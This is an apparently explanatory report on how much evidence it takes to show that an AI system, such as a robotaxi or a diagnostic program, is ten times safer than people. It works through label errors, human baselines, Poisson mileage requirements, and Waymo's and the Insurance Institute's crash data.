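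The apparent ratio is 5.9 / 1.49, or about 4. The wrong labels add roughly 100 errors to both the reader's 500 real errors and the program's 50, so they inflate the program's count by a much larger proportion. Even a perfect program would seem to make 100 errors, so no program could appear more than 5.9 times better than this reader. For the true ratio of 10 to appear as at least 9, no more than about 6 labels in 10,000 could be wrong.

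Mistakes in the labels are often not random. Suppose the experts who wrote the labels found the same scans difficult as the human reader did, so that all 100 wrong labels match her mistakes. Her measured error count falls to 400, the program's stays at 149, and the apparent ratio drops to 2.7. The opposite can happen if the program learned from labels with the same flaws as those in the test. If all 50 of its errors match wrong labels, it is marked wrong only on the other 50 mislabelled scans. The human's count stays at 590, so the apparent ratio is 11.8, which is higher than the true ratio.

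Researchers could recheck every scan on which the program and the label disagree. If the wrong labels are random, this finds nearly all of them and restores a ratio close to 10. If the program has learned the labels' mistakes, rechecking makes the problem worse. It removes the program's 50 apparent errors but misses its 50 real ones, because the program and the label agree on those scans, so the program seems perfect. A biopsy or a year of follow-up is a better reference standard because it doesn't depend on how anyone read the image, but doctors rarely biopsy patients whose scans look healthy.

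### People as a baseline for general-purpose AI

A chatbot or coding agent can do thousands of tasks, and each would need its own human baseline. In a 2025 review, Kevin Wei and colleagues examined 115 human baselines from evaluations of such models and concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to compare people and AI reliably. A claim that a model is "better than humans" may therefore rest on a handful of people whose skills, pay and working conditions the reader cannot find out.

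*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do with dangerous chemistry and biology. It calls for developers to state how many people took the human version of a test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few.

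In these tests, a high score is a warning sign, so a weak human baseline makes a model look more dangerous. A model that outperforms undergraduates at planning a dangerous experiment may still do worse than experienced virologists. A developer eager to release the model would therefore prefer to compare it with the virologists, whereas in driving or medicine the same developer would benefit from a weak baseline.

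Human performance can also serve as the scale for measuring AI. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR stated that only 5 of its 31 longest tasks had measured human times, while the other 26 had estimates. If people actually need half as long as METR estimates for those 26 tasks, a model that completes them will appear able to handle tasks twice as long as it really can. Measuring the times would require paying skilled people to spend many hours on each task, and some would not finish.

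## How much evidence would show a tenfold advantage

Even with the right human baseline, a tenfold claim takes a lot of data to test, because serious harm is rare. Americans drive about 90 million miles for every road death. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of covering 100 million miles without a death, so doing so is weak evidence that a fleet is safer than people, let alone ten times safer.

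### From a clean record to a limit on the rate

The one-in-three figure comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing a given number of rare, independent events. If a harm occurs at an average rate of *r* per mile and a fleet drives *n* miles, the expected number of events is *m* = *r* × *n*. If we divide those miles into *N* short stretches, each with a chance *m*/*N* of an event, the chance of no events is (1 − *m*/*N*)ᴺ, which approaches exp(−*m*) as the stretches get shorter. The chance of exactly *x* events is *m*ˣ exp(−*m*) / *x*!, where *x*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *x*.

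If the expected number is 3, the chance of none is exp(−3), or 5%. So if a fleet has no events over a distance in which human drivers would average three, either it is safer than they are or it has had the kind of luck that comes one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/*n*. (The 1/√*n* approximation for chance variation is no help here, because it gives an infinite error when the count is zero.)

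To show that a fleet is *k* times safer than people, that upper limit has to fall to *r*/*k*, which takes 3*k*/*r* miles without an event. Showing that the fleet is ten times safer therefore takes ten times as many event-free miles as showing that it is as safe as people.

The 3 in the formula assumes 95% confidence. At 99% it becomes 4.6, and at 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, it is 0.7. Mobileye's estimate that a thousandfold claim would take 30 billion miles is based on one expected event, which gives 63% confidence. At 95%, the same claim would take 90 billion miles.

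### The miles needed for deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show a rate ten times lower, they would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death, which would take 125 years.

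The latest full-year rate is almost the same. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, showing parity would take 273 million miles, and showing a tenfold advantage would take 2.73 billion. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about the parity distance by June 2026.

For the first half of 2026, Potter (2026), in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports NHTSA's death rate of 1.02, while Carrier Management (2026) reports the National Safety Council's rate of 1.12. Showing a tenfold advantage would require 2.94 billion miles using NHTSA's rate and 2.68 billion using the Council's. The full-year rate is safer to use because the death rate is usually lower in the early months.

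The death rate from human driving also changes over the years it would take to run such a test. The US rate was 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014, rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell to 1.10 in 2025. A fleet with a rate of 0.12 would have been 11.5 times safer than human drivers in 2021 but only 9.2 times safer than those in 2025. Kalra and Paddock acknowledged that their estimates were optimistic because they treated the human rate as a known number.

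The required mileage also depends on whether one counts deaths or vehicles in fatal crashes. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, cites an earlier calculation by Smith that counted vehicles. In 2009 data there was one such vehicle for every 65 million miles, so showing parity with human drivers would take 300 million miles at 99% confidence and about 195 million at 95%. Counting crashes also suits the Poisson formula better, because deaths in the same crash are not independent events.

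### A good system would usually fail

A system exactly ten times safer than people would pass the zero-death test only 5% of the time, and even much safer systems would often fail. Over 2.73 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 30 deaths. The tenfold-safer system would cause 3 on average, which gives it a 5% chance of causing none.

| True safety ratio | Deaths expected over 2.73 billion miles | Chance of passing with none |
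|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 50 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 74% |

The system would have to be about 134 times safer than people to have an 80% chance of passing. Establishing a tenfold advantage therefore takes at least 2.73 billion miles, and a company whose system is excellent but not that safe should plan for much more.

A more realistic test allows some deaths. Its designer has to limit both the chance of passing a system that is not ten times safer and the chance of failing one that is. A test's power is its chance of passing a good system, and 80% is a common target. Suppose the system is 20 times safer, and the regulator wants at most a 5% chance of passing one that is only ten times safer.

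The test could run for about 19 billion miles, the distance over which human drivers would cause 210 deaths at a rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. The system would pass if it caused 13 or fewer. A system ten times safer than human drivers would average 21 deaths and pass 4% of the time, while one 20 times safer would average 10.5 and pass 83% of the time. Passing requires a measured ratio of at least 210/13, or about 16, so a system measured as 11 or 12 times safer would fail.

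Kalra and Paddock's shortcut formula for calculations like this puts the requirement at only 124 expected human deaths, or about 11 billion miles, because it replaces the Poisson distribution with a bell curve. Under exact Poisson probabilities, a test of that length would have a power of 57%, well short of 80%. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) likewise criticizes mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

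The amount of driving needed depends heavily on how far the system's true safety ratio is above ten. To have an 80% chance of showing at least a tenfold advantage, a system 30 times safer than human drivers needs about 8 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have about 92 deaths. A system 15 times safer needs about 45 billion miles, or about 500 expected deaths under human driving. No amount of driving would reliably show that a system exactly ten times safer is at least ten times safer.

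Americans drive 19 billion miles in about two days, so a technology in general use could plausibly cover that distance. But the tenfold rule requires the evidence before general use begins. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the same problem even for a standard of parity with human drivers, since it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

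### The same test for a diagnostic program

Medicine needs fewer cases because errors are much more common than road deaths. If doctors make 2 errors in every 1,000 cases, a tenfold claim needs 3 × 10 / 0.002 = 15,000 cases without an error. The more realistic test, for a program truly 20 times better, needs 210 / 0.002 = 105,000 cases. A large hospital group might have that many scans in its archive, and a program could read them without putting a patient at risk.

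The labels would have to be nearly perfect, though, because if one in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect program will almost certainly fail the zero-error test. The cases also have to be ones in which the error could happen, so only patients with cancer count towards a test of missed cancers. If radiologists miss 20 cancers in 100, showing that a program misses a tenth as many would take 150 cancers with none missed. A screening programme that finds 5 cancers per 1,000 people would have to screen 30,000 people to find that many.

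### Counting lesser harms

The most direct way to shorten a road test is to count events more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock used 2013 rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table extends their parity figures to the two tenfold tests.

| Test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
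| Tenfold, no events | 2.75 billion | 39 million | 16 million |
| Tenfold, if truly 20 times safer, 80% power | 19 billion | 273 million | 111 million |

One company could drive the distances in the last two columns. But using injuries to judge deaths assumes that the AI system reduces both by the same factor. At the 2013 rates, one person died for every 71 who were injured. Suppose an automated car injures a tenth as many people per mile as human drivers do, but one in 7 of those people dies because the car's rare failures happen at full speed. The car would pass a tenfold test on injuries but kill about as many people per mile as human drivers do.

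Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much larger for serious crashes than for injury-causing crashes overall, which suggests that the advantage can vary with the severity of the harm. Using all injury-causing crashes would therefore understate Waymo's advantage in serious ones, but in other cases a lesser harm could overstate the advantage. The connection also weakens as the lesser harm becomes less like the one that matters. A light bump in a car park, for example, may have little in common with hitting a pedestrian at 40 miles per hour.

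A regulator who cares about injuries for their own sake doesn't need the assumption, because 273 million miles are enough to demonstrate a tenfold reduction in injuries. Only the claim about deaths still depends on the assumption.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Simulation can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on real roads. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in a virtual copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They built simulated traffic from recordings of real driving. The simulated human drivers crashed with each other at a rate of 2.93 crashes per million miles, very close to the 3.00 in Michigan crash records.

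They then made the surrounding cars behave dangerously much more often. To keep this from inflating the estimated crash rate, they gave each crash proportionally less weight. If a driver runs a red light in front of the test car once in 100,000 miles of ordinary traffic, and the simulation makes it happen once in 100 miles, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, gives the same average as ordinary simulated driving with much less computing.

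From about 3,500 laps, the researchers estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, which gives it a safety ratio of about 0.001. In a separate test of basic skills, where a single collision meant failure, it passed 6 of 14. When pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of cases. The laps also exposed a fault that a list of standard scenarios would be unlikely to include. If another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

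Simulation is well suited to this kind of result, since no plausible error in the traffic model could turn a ratio of 0.001 into 1. It is less suited to confirming a ratio of 10, because a small omission distorts the result more when the system is safer. Henry Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true position of every object instead of making it interpret camera and laser data, so their simulation could not include failures of perception. Suppose a system crashes 0.3 times per million miles in such a simulation, for a ratio of 10 against the human rate of 3. If poor perception adds another 0.1 crashes per million miles on the road, the true ratio is 7.5.

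The team also ran ten test cases on the physical track using a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software. In each case, a dummy car turned across the Tesla's path or a dummy child stepped into the road. The Tesla passed all ten, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in cases like these, but the team was only trying to show that the method works on a real car.

### Releasing a system in stages

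Another option is to permit a small fleet first, then a larger one if the small fleet performs well enough. Changing Lanes describes such stages in the Families for Safe Streets framework, with example thresholds of 2 and 4 for supervised pilots. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend that regulators run pilot studies, review the results on a schedule and change the requirements as they learn.

Staging limits the harm from a bad system, because fewer cars are on the road when its faults appear, but it does little to reduce the data each threshold requires. A zero-death test needs 545 million miles for a ratio of 2 and 1.1 billion for a ratio of 4, so the early stages have to rely on injuries and crashes and assume that these predict deaths. Staging also assumes that supervised driving on selected streets predicts how the system will later drive unsupervised and on other streets.

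Repeated tests make it more likely that a system will pass when it shouldn't. If such a system has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. A company gets this advantage if it restarts the count after every bad stretch. Medical researchers who look at trial results before the end set a stricter standard for each look. A regulator could do the same, but the test would then require more miles.

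### Borrowing evidence from other cities

Insurers face a version of this problem whenever they set a price for a customer with a short record. They usually blend the customer's own record with the average for similar customers, giving the customer's record more weight as it grows. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. The data include every reportable crash, however minor and whoever was at fault.

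| Area | Miles driven (estimated) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on its own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's own record has a weight of only 0.12, so most of its estimate comes from the overall average of 5.59. That is sensible if Austin's high rate is mostly due to chance or bad data. Bad data may explain part of it, because Jang had to estimate each area's mileage from its share of Waymo's past driving, which would overstate the crash rate wherever driving had recently grown fastest. But if Waymo's cars do crash 10 times per million miles in Austin, the blended figure is 40% too low.

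Pooling data assumes that places resemble each other, so a regulator can't rely on it to learn whether a system is unusually dangerous in one place. An insurer can accept the error more easily, because a price that is too low in one city may be balanced by one that is too high in another. But if pooling understates the risk in Austin, overstating it elsewhere doesn't make the people of Austin any safer.

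Jang also built a fuller model that estimates a new city's crash rate by giving more weight to data from the cities it most resembles in street layout, pedestrians and crash history. For Miami, before any local driving, the model's 95% range ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250. The ranges for Boston and Denver were narrower but still spanned factors of about 58 and 19. With data from only four cities, weighting by resemblance predicted no better than treating the cities as interchangeable. Jang's simulations suggest that showing a benefit reliably would take about twelve cities.

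The middle estimates for the three new cities, between 0.7 and 1.2, are also lower than the rate in any of the four existing ones. This is probably because they leave out the effect of the software version behind nearly all the crashes, which multiplies the rate by about six in Jang's model. So they are better read as a demonstration of the method than as forecasts.

### When the software changes

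A software update can change how an entire fleet drives overnight, while a human's driving changes slowly. Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in risk. Ignoring the miles driven with older versions would still waste information, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged. Counting those miles in full would let a company keep its good record after introducing a serious fault.

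A compromise is to discount the miles driven by earlier versions. If a fleet drives 100 million miles with each version, and a regulator counts the previous version's miles at half their value, the one before at a quarter, and so on, the total can never exceed 100 + 50 + 25 + …, or 200 million miles. The fleet could then drive for decades without a death and never reach the 273 million miles needed to show parity on deaths. It could still pass the injury tests, which, if there are no injuries, take 3.9 million miles to show parity and 39 million to show a tenfold advantage.

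How much to discount evidence from earlier versions depends on what changed. A corrected map of one junction should require almost no discount, while a new system for predicting pedestrians might justify collecting the evidence again from scratch. Outsiders usually cannot judge this. The public data that Jang used, for example, has only three version labels, and one of them covers about 99% of the crashes.

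A medical program is easier to retest, because the new version can quickly read the same 15,000 scans. But the developer must not have used those scans to improve it. Otherwise, a clean result may show only that the program has learned the answers.

### Separate data for every domain

The Guard half of the Gain and Guard Rule forbids a system to be worse than human drivers in any single domain. For deaths, showing this can take more evidence than showing a tenfold average advantage, although it sounds much easier. If a regulator recognizes 20 domains and wants proof of parity in each, the system needs 273 million death-free miles in every one, or about 5.5 billion in total, which is twice the minimum for the tenfold claim.

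Even a system ten times safer than people in every domain would almost certainly fail to keep a clean record in all 20. It would cause an average of 0.3 deaths per domain, which gives it a 74% chance of causing none in a given domain. Its chance of causing none in all 20 is 0.74 to the 20th power, or about 1 in 400.

The regulator could reverse the burden of proof and fail a system only where the data show that it is worse than human drivers. But this rule would offer almost no protection in small domains. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would average 0.11 deaths, and a system three times as dangerous would average 0.33. That system would have a 72% chance of causing no deaths, in which case the data would not show that it was worse.

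Counting injuries makes the clause workable. Suppose a system drives about 10 million miles in each domain. Human drivers would injure 7.75 people on average over that distance, and the regulator could pass the system in that domain if it injures three or fewer. A system no better than people would pass in a given domain 5% of the time, while one that was ten times safer everywhere would have an 85% chance of passing in all 20. The test would take about 200 million miles in total, less than Waymo has already driven, although Waymo's miles are not spread evenly over 20 domains. The traffic violations that Changing Lanes suggests counting, such as passing a stopped school bus, would be even easier to use, because regulators can observe them directly instead of estimating the rate of a rare event.

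A regulator could also use a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mention. This test allows a small shortfall, so a system only has to show that it is not worse than people by more than a set limit. If the limit were twice the human rate, each domain would need half as many death-free miles. Families who wrote "never worse" into their rule may not accept that limit, though it applies to what the data can rule out and does not permit a company to build a car that dangerous.

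The human baseline is also less certain in a small domain. NHTSA estimates that deaths in Washington, D.C. fell from 47 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and that the rate fell from 1.37 to 0.75 per 100 million miles. Carrier Management reports that the National Safety Council's count for the first half of 2026 was up 133%. A fleet with a steady rate of 1.0 would have been safer than the city's drivers in 2024 but more dangerous in 2025. In Rhode Island, where the 2025 rate was only 0.47, showing a tenfold advantage would take 6.4 billion miles without a death, about four-fifths of the miles driven in the state in a year.

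The same calculation applies to a hospital that wants to show a program is no worse than its doctors for any group of patients. If the doctors make 2 errors per 1,000 cases, the hospital needs 1,500 error-free cases from each group. For a group that makes up 2% of patients, it would have to collect 75,000 cases to get 1,500 from that group.

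## What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo's public record of driverless miles is the largest, so it is the best available test of the tenfold rule. Its cars meet the tenfold standard for some kinds of harm but not for others.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in each kind of crash and usually the number of crashes avoided. The table uses the September 2026 release, and most of its counts come from these two figures. The counts of airbag deployments in Waymo's own cars come from its rates and mileage. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

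| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Safety ratio | 95% interval | Ratio in the March data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 19 | 6.6 to 94 | 17 |
| Airbag inflated in the Waymo car | 286 | 13 | 22 | 13 to 41 | 19 |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 5.5 | 4.4 to 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 5.6 | 4.8 to 6.5 | 5.5 |

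Waymo's best estimate is that its cars are well over ten times safer than human drivers on serious injuries, but the true ratio could be below seven. The March data were slightly weaker, with 3 crashes against 50 expected and an interval for the ratio from 5.7 to 81. Over the next three months, the benchmark predicted about 8 more serious crashes, and Waymo had none. A fleet ten times safer than people would have a 45% chance of no serious crashes in that period, and a fleet five times safer would have a 20% chance.

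The count of 3 could also rise. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it lists a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication.

Two of the 3 serious crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix, so Waymo can report a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Atlanta, this means no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 2 over that distance, but they would have none about one time in seven.

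Airbag deployment in the Waymo car is the only outcome in the table with an interval entirely above ten. This measure is narrow, because a car's own airbags often don't deploy when another vehicle hits it from behind. In more than 60 of the 80 crashes in which any airbag deployed, none deployed in the Waymo car. Including those crashes lowers the ratio to 5.5.

### The Insurance Institute's count

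The most useful outside check is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which found Waymo's cars about three times safer than human drivers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The study used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. These reports at the time included very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

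Teoh's team reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 separate incidents to make the two records comparable. They then removed those that were not crashes, took place off public roads or happened while a person was driving. They read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

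Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, a rate of 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% interval for the safety ratio is 2.5 to 4. For crashes with a known injury, the ratio is about 5, with an interval of 3 to 9.

The ratio depends heavily on how the crashes are screened, though it stays below ten in the cases here. Teoh's team answered a definite "yes" for only 25 of the 64 crashes, and counting those alone would raise the ratio to 8. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, however trivial, would lower it to about 0.5 and make the cars look twice as dangerous as people.

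The team checked their answers against signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. They took this as evidence that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes. But 16% of the 577 "no" crashes is about 92, slightly more than the 88 or so police-involved crashes that the team kept. Police may also give more attention to a robotaxi than to an ordinary car with the same dent, so the check doesn't settle whether the screening was too lenient.

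The results by city are harder to reconcile with Waymo's.

| City | Institute: all crashes police would typically hear about | Institute: injury crashes | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 4.2 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| San Francisco | 1.5 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Los Angeles | 3.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Austin | 0.97 | no injury crashes | 6.2 |

The Austin figure of 0.97 comes from 2 crashes in about half a million miles, which is too little driving to support any conclusion. Waymo's injury ratio for San Francisco is the highest of the four cities, while the Institute's is the lowest of the three it could calculate.

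Much of the difference comes from the human benchmarks. Teoh's team used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, where human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark, which gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, is 6.71 per million miles. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5, but even without the correction it is 3.6 times Teoh's. In Phoenix, the two benchmarks are almost identical without the correction.

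Waymo's weighting suits the comparison better, but the overall result depends heavily on the accuracy of the San Francisco benchmark, which accounts for about 553 of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. If that benchmark were half as high, Waymo's overall injury ratio would fall from 5.6 to 4.1.

### Crashes that other drivers cause

Waymo's advantage varies enormously with the type of crash.

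| Type of injury-causing crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 36 |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 27 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 13 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 7.2 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 1.9 |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury-causing crashes. Excluding rear-end crashes, Waymo had 95, compared with a benchmark of 855, a ratio of 9. To reach a ratio of ten with all crash types included, Waymo could have had at most 102 crashes, and it had 88 rear-end crashes alone.

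When a Waymo is in a rear-end crash, it is usually the car that gets hit. In Teoh and colleagues' data on two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver ran into a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo ran into another vehicle twice. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all operators of driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, these cars hit the vehicle in front about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two happen equally often. In *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), the Los Angeles Times counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far that year, and the Waymo was standing still in 82 of them.

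While people drive most of the other cars, software can only partly control whether a car achieves a tenfold cut in all injury crashes. Suppose half of a typical driver's crashes were entirely other people's fault and impossible to avoid. A car that never made a mistake would still have half as many crashes as that driver, a safety ratio of only 2. Waymo's ratio is higher because many crashes that other people start are avoidable, especially at intersections.

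A robotaxi could still contribute to rear-end crashes by braking abruptly. If Waymo's cars did this often, human drivers should rear-end them more often than they rear-end each other. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although the difference could be due to chance.

Insurance claims also help account for fault, because a liability insurer generally pays other people only when its customer is legally responsible. Swiss Re's study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found that human drivers had 10 times Waymo's rate of bodily injury claims, even when the comparison was limited to newer cars. That ratio is probably higher than Waymo's 5.6 for injury crashes partly because many of those crashes were someone else's fault. Waymo employees helped write both this study and an earlier one, which covered 3.8 million miles and found no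 bodily injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers.

NBC Bay Area reports that some traffic safety experts consider Waymo's mileage too small for definitive comparisons, since people drive so much more. Waymo replies that the size of the human record hardly matters once it is large. It calculates that with its 34 airbag crashes, the uncertainty interval is almost the same whether the human benchmark comes from 100 million miles or from trillions. Waymo is right about the human record, but most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count, which is its own. Its 183 injury crashes are enough for a fairly precise ratio, but its 3 serious ones are too few.

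### Whether Waymo meets the tenfold rule

The Gain and Guard Rule requires a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes, and Waymo's published record doesn't show one for any of the three.

Waymo's interval for injury-causing crashes reaches only 6.5, and the Institute's interval for crashes in general reaches only 4, so both fall short of ten. The Guard part of the rule, which forbids a system to be worse than people anywhere, looks easier to meet. Waymo's own injury ratio is above 1 in all five cities, from 2.9 in Los Angeles to 10 in San Francisco. But a city's average could hide a smaller domain in which the cars are worse than people.

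Waymo would fail the Families for Safe Streets rule if regulators adopted it as written. A supporter could argue instead for a rule that gives the most weight to serious injuries, or one that holds a company responsible only for the crashes its cars cause. Both are reasonable, and Waymo would have a much better case under either.

The injury part of the rule is also hard to check because it refers to the rate of injuries, while Waymo counts crashes in which someone was hurt, and a crash can injure several people. NHTSA's data doesn't show how many people were hurt either, because each report gives only the worst injury in the crash. Waymo says "at least 841 people" avoided injury, but it reached that figure by assuming one injured person for each crash avoided.

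Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately, so it includes them with serious injuries. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. One was a collision in San Francisco between an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. In another, in Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. The third killed a pedestrian in Dallas this August, after the period that Waymo's latest figures cover.

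The Institute's data allow a rough comparison with human drivers. Drivers in its four urban areas were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would average about 6 over 271.3 million miles. If the San Francisco and Arizona crashes were Waymo's only fatal ones in that distance, its safety ratio is 3, with an interval from 0.8 to 25. Its cars could therefore be anywhere from slightly more dangerous than human drivers to more than ten times safer.

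### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive empty between passengers or on the way to charge. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo car had no occupants who could be injured.

Jang estimated how much this matters, using crashes from all operators that passed a minimum level of severity.

| Vehicle | Share of crashes in which anyone was injured |
|---|---|
| Human-driven | 65.6% |
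| Driverless, all | 28.1% |
| Driverless, with a passenger | 43.8% |
| Driverless, empty | 13.8% |

The gap between human-driven and driverless vehicles is 37.5 percentage points. It shrinks to 21.8 points when the driverless car has a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of it. The occupancy data come from a question about seat belts on the federal form and don't depend on the language model Jang used to classify crash types. But cars with passengers may travel at different times and on different routes from empty ones, which could also affect how often people get hurt.

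Jang measured how often a crash injures someone, while Waymo's ratio also reflects how often its cars crash, so the 42% can't be read as the share of Waymo's reduction in injuries that isn't real. For a rough correction, suppose that all of Waymo's cars had carried passengers and that its injury crashes had risen in the same proportion as Jang's share, from 28.1% to 43.8%. Waymo would then have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and its ratio would be 3.6 instead of 5.6.

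Waymo reasonably replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. If empty cars explained most of its advantage, the injury ratio should be much higher than the airbag ratio, but the two are nearly identical (5.6 and 5.5). The comparison is imperfect because many injuries happen in crashes too gentle to inflate an airbag, and because Waymo corrects only the injury benchmark for unreported crashes. It is still evidence against empty cars having a very large effect.

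Whether to make the correction depends on the decision. A woman choosing between a robotaxi and her own car should use the figure for occupied robotaxis, because she would be riding in one. A city council can fairly count not having a driver as a benefit, since a person who isn't in the car can't be injured there. But the council should also count the extra driving. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, it drives 200 miles to carry people 100 miles. Compared with private cars that make the same trips without empty miles, its safety ratio per passenger trip is half its ratio per mile.

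### Who collected the evidence

Waymo has a conflict of interest because it runs the cars, employs the researchers and chooses the benchmark. But it publishes the case numbers, mileage and benchmark data that an outsider needs to repeat the calculation, and NHTSA can investigate if it finds inconsistencies in Waymo's crash reports. Turnbull (2026) reports the company's claim to ten peer-reviewed studies in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*. Waymo's peer-reviewed crash comparisons cover 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The latest figures use the same methods, so the reviews support the methods more than the newest counts.

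The Institute's study is more independent, but it still relies on Waymo's mileage. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10%, the ratio would be 10% too high. The study also relies on the companies' descriptions of their crashes, which can be misleading. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other, based on such descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only 7. Three experienced researchers may do better than the model, but they had the same kind of text to work from.

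Even with perfect data, the results would apply only to the kind of driving that produced them. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The comparison is still fair, because the human benchmark comes from the same areas. But the data include little or no driving in snow, and Waymo excludes freeways because it has driven too little on them. The ratios therefore don't cover the freeway driving that California banned.

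### Tesla and the other companies

Outsiders cannot test the other companies in the same way. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because its competitors publish very limited mileage or none. The researchers counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported, but without the mileage, outsiders cannot tell from that count whether Cruise was safer than people.

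Tesla's safety claim to regulators is about its supervised system, so the record behind it reflects both the software and the driver. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes over some distance. Tesla's software alone would have 20, but attentive customers take over in time to prevent 18 of them. Together, the software and driver have 2 crashes, which is a safety ratio of 5. The software alone has a ratio of 0.5, so removing the driver would make the car ten times more dangerous.

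A fair comparison would also have to match the cars' ages and the types of road they drive on, since drivers can switch the software off before a difficult junction. These problems mean we can't tell from a low crash rate how the software would perform without supervision, though they don't show that supervised Teslas are dangerous.

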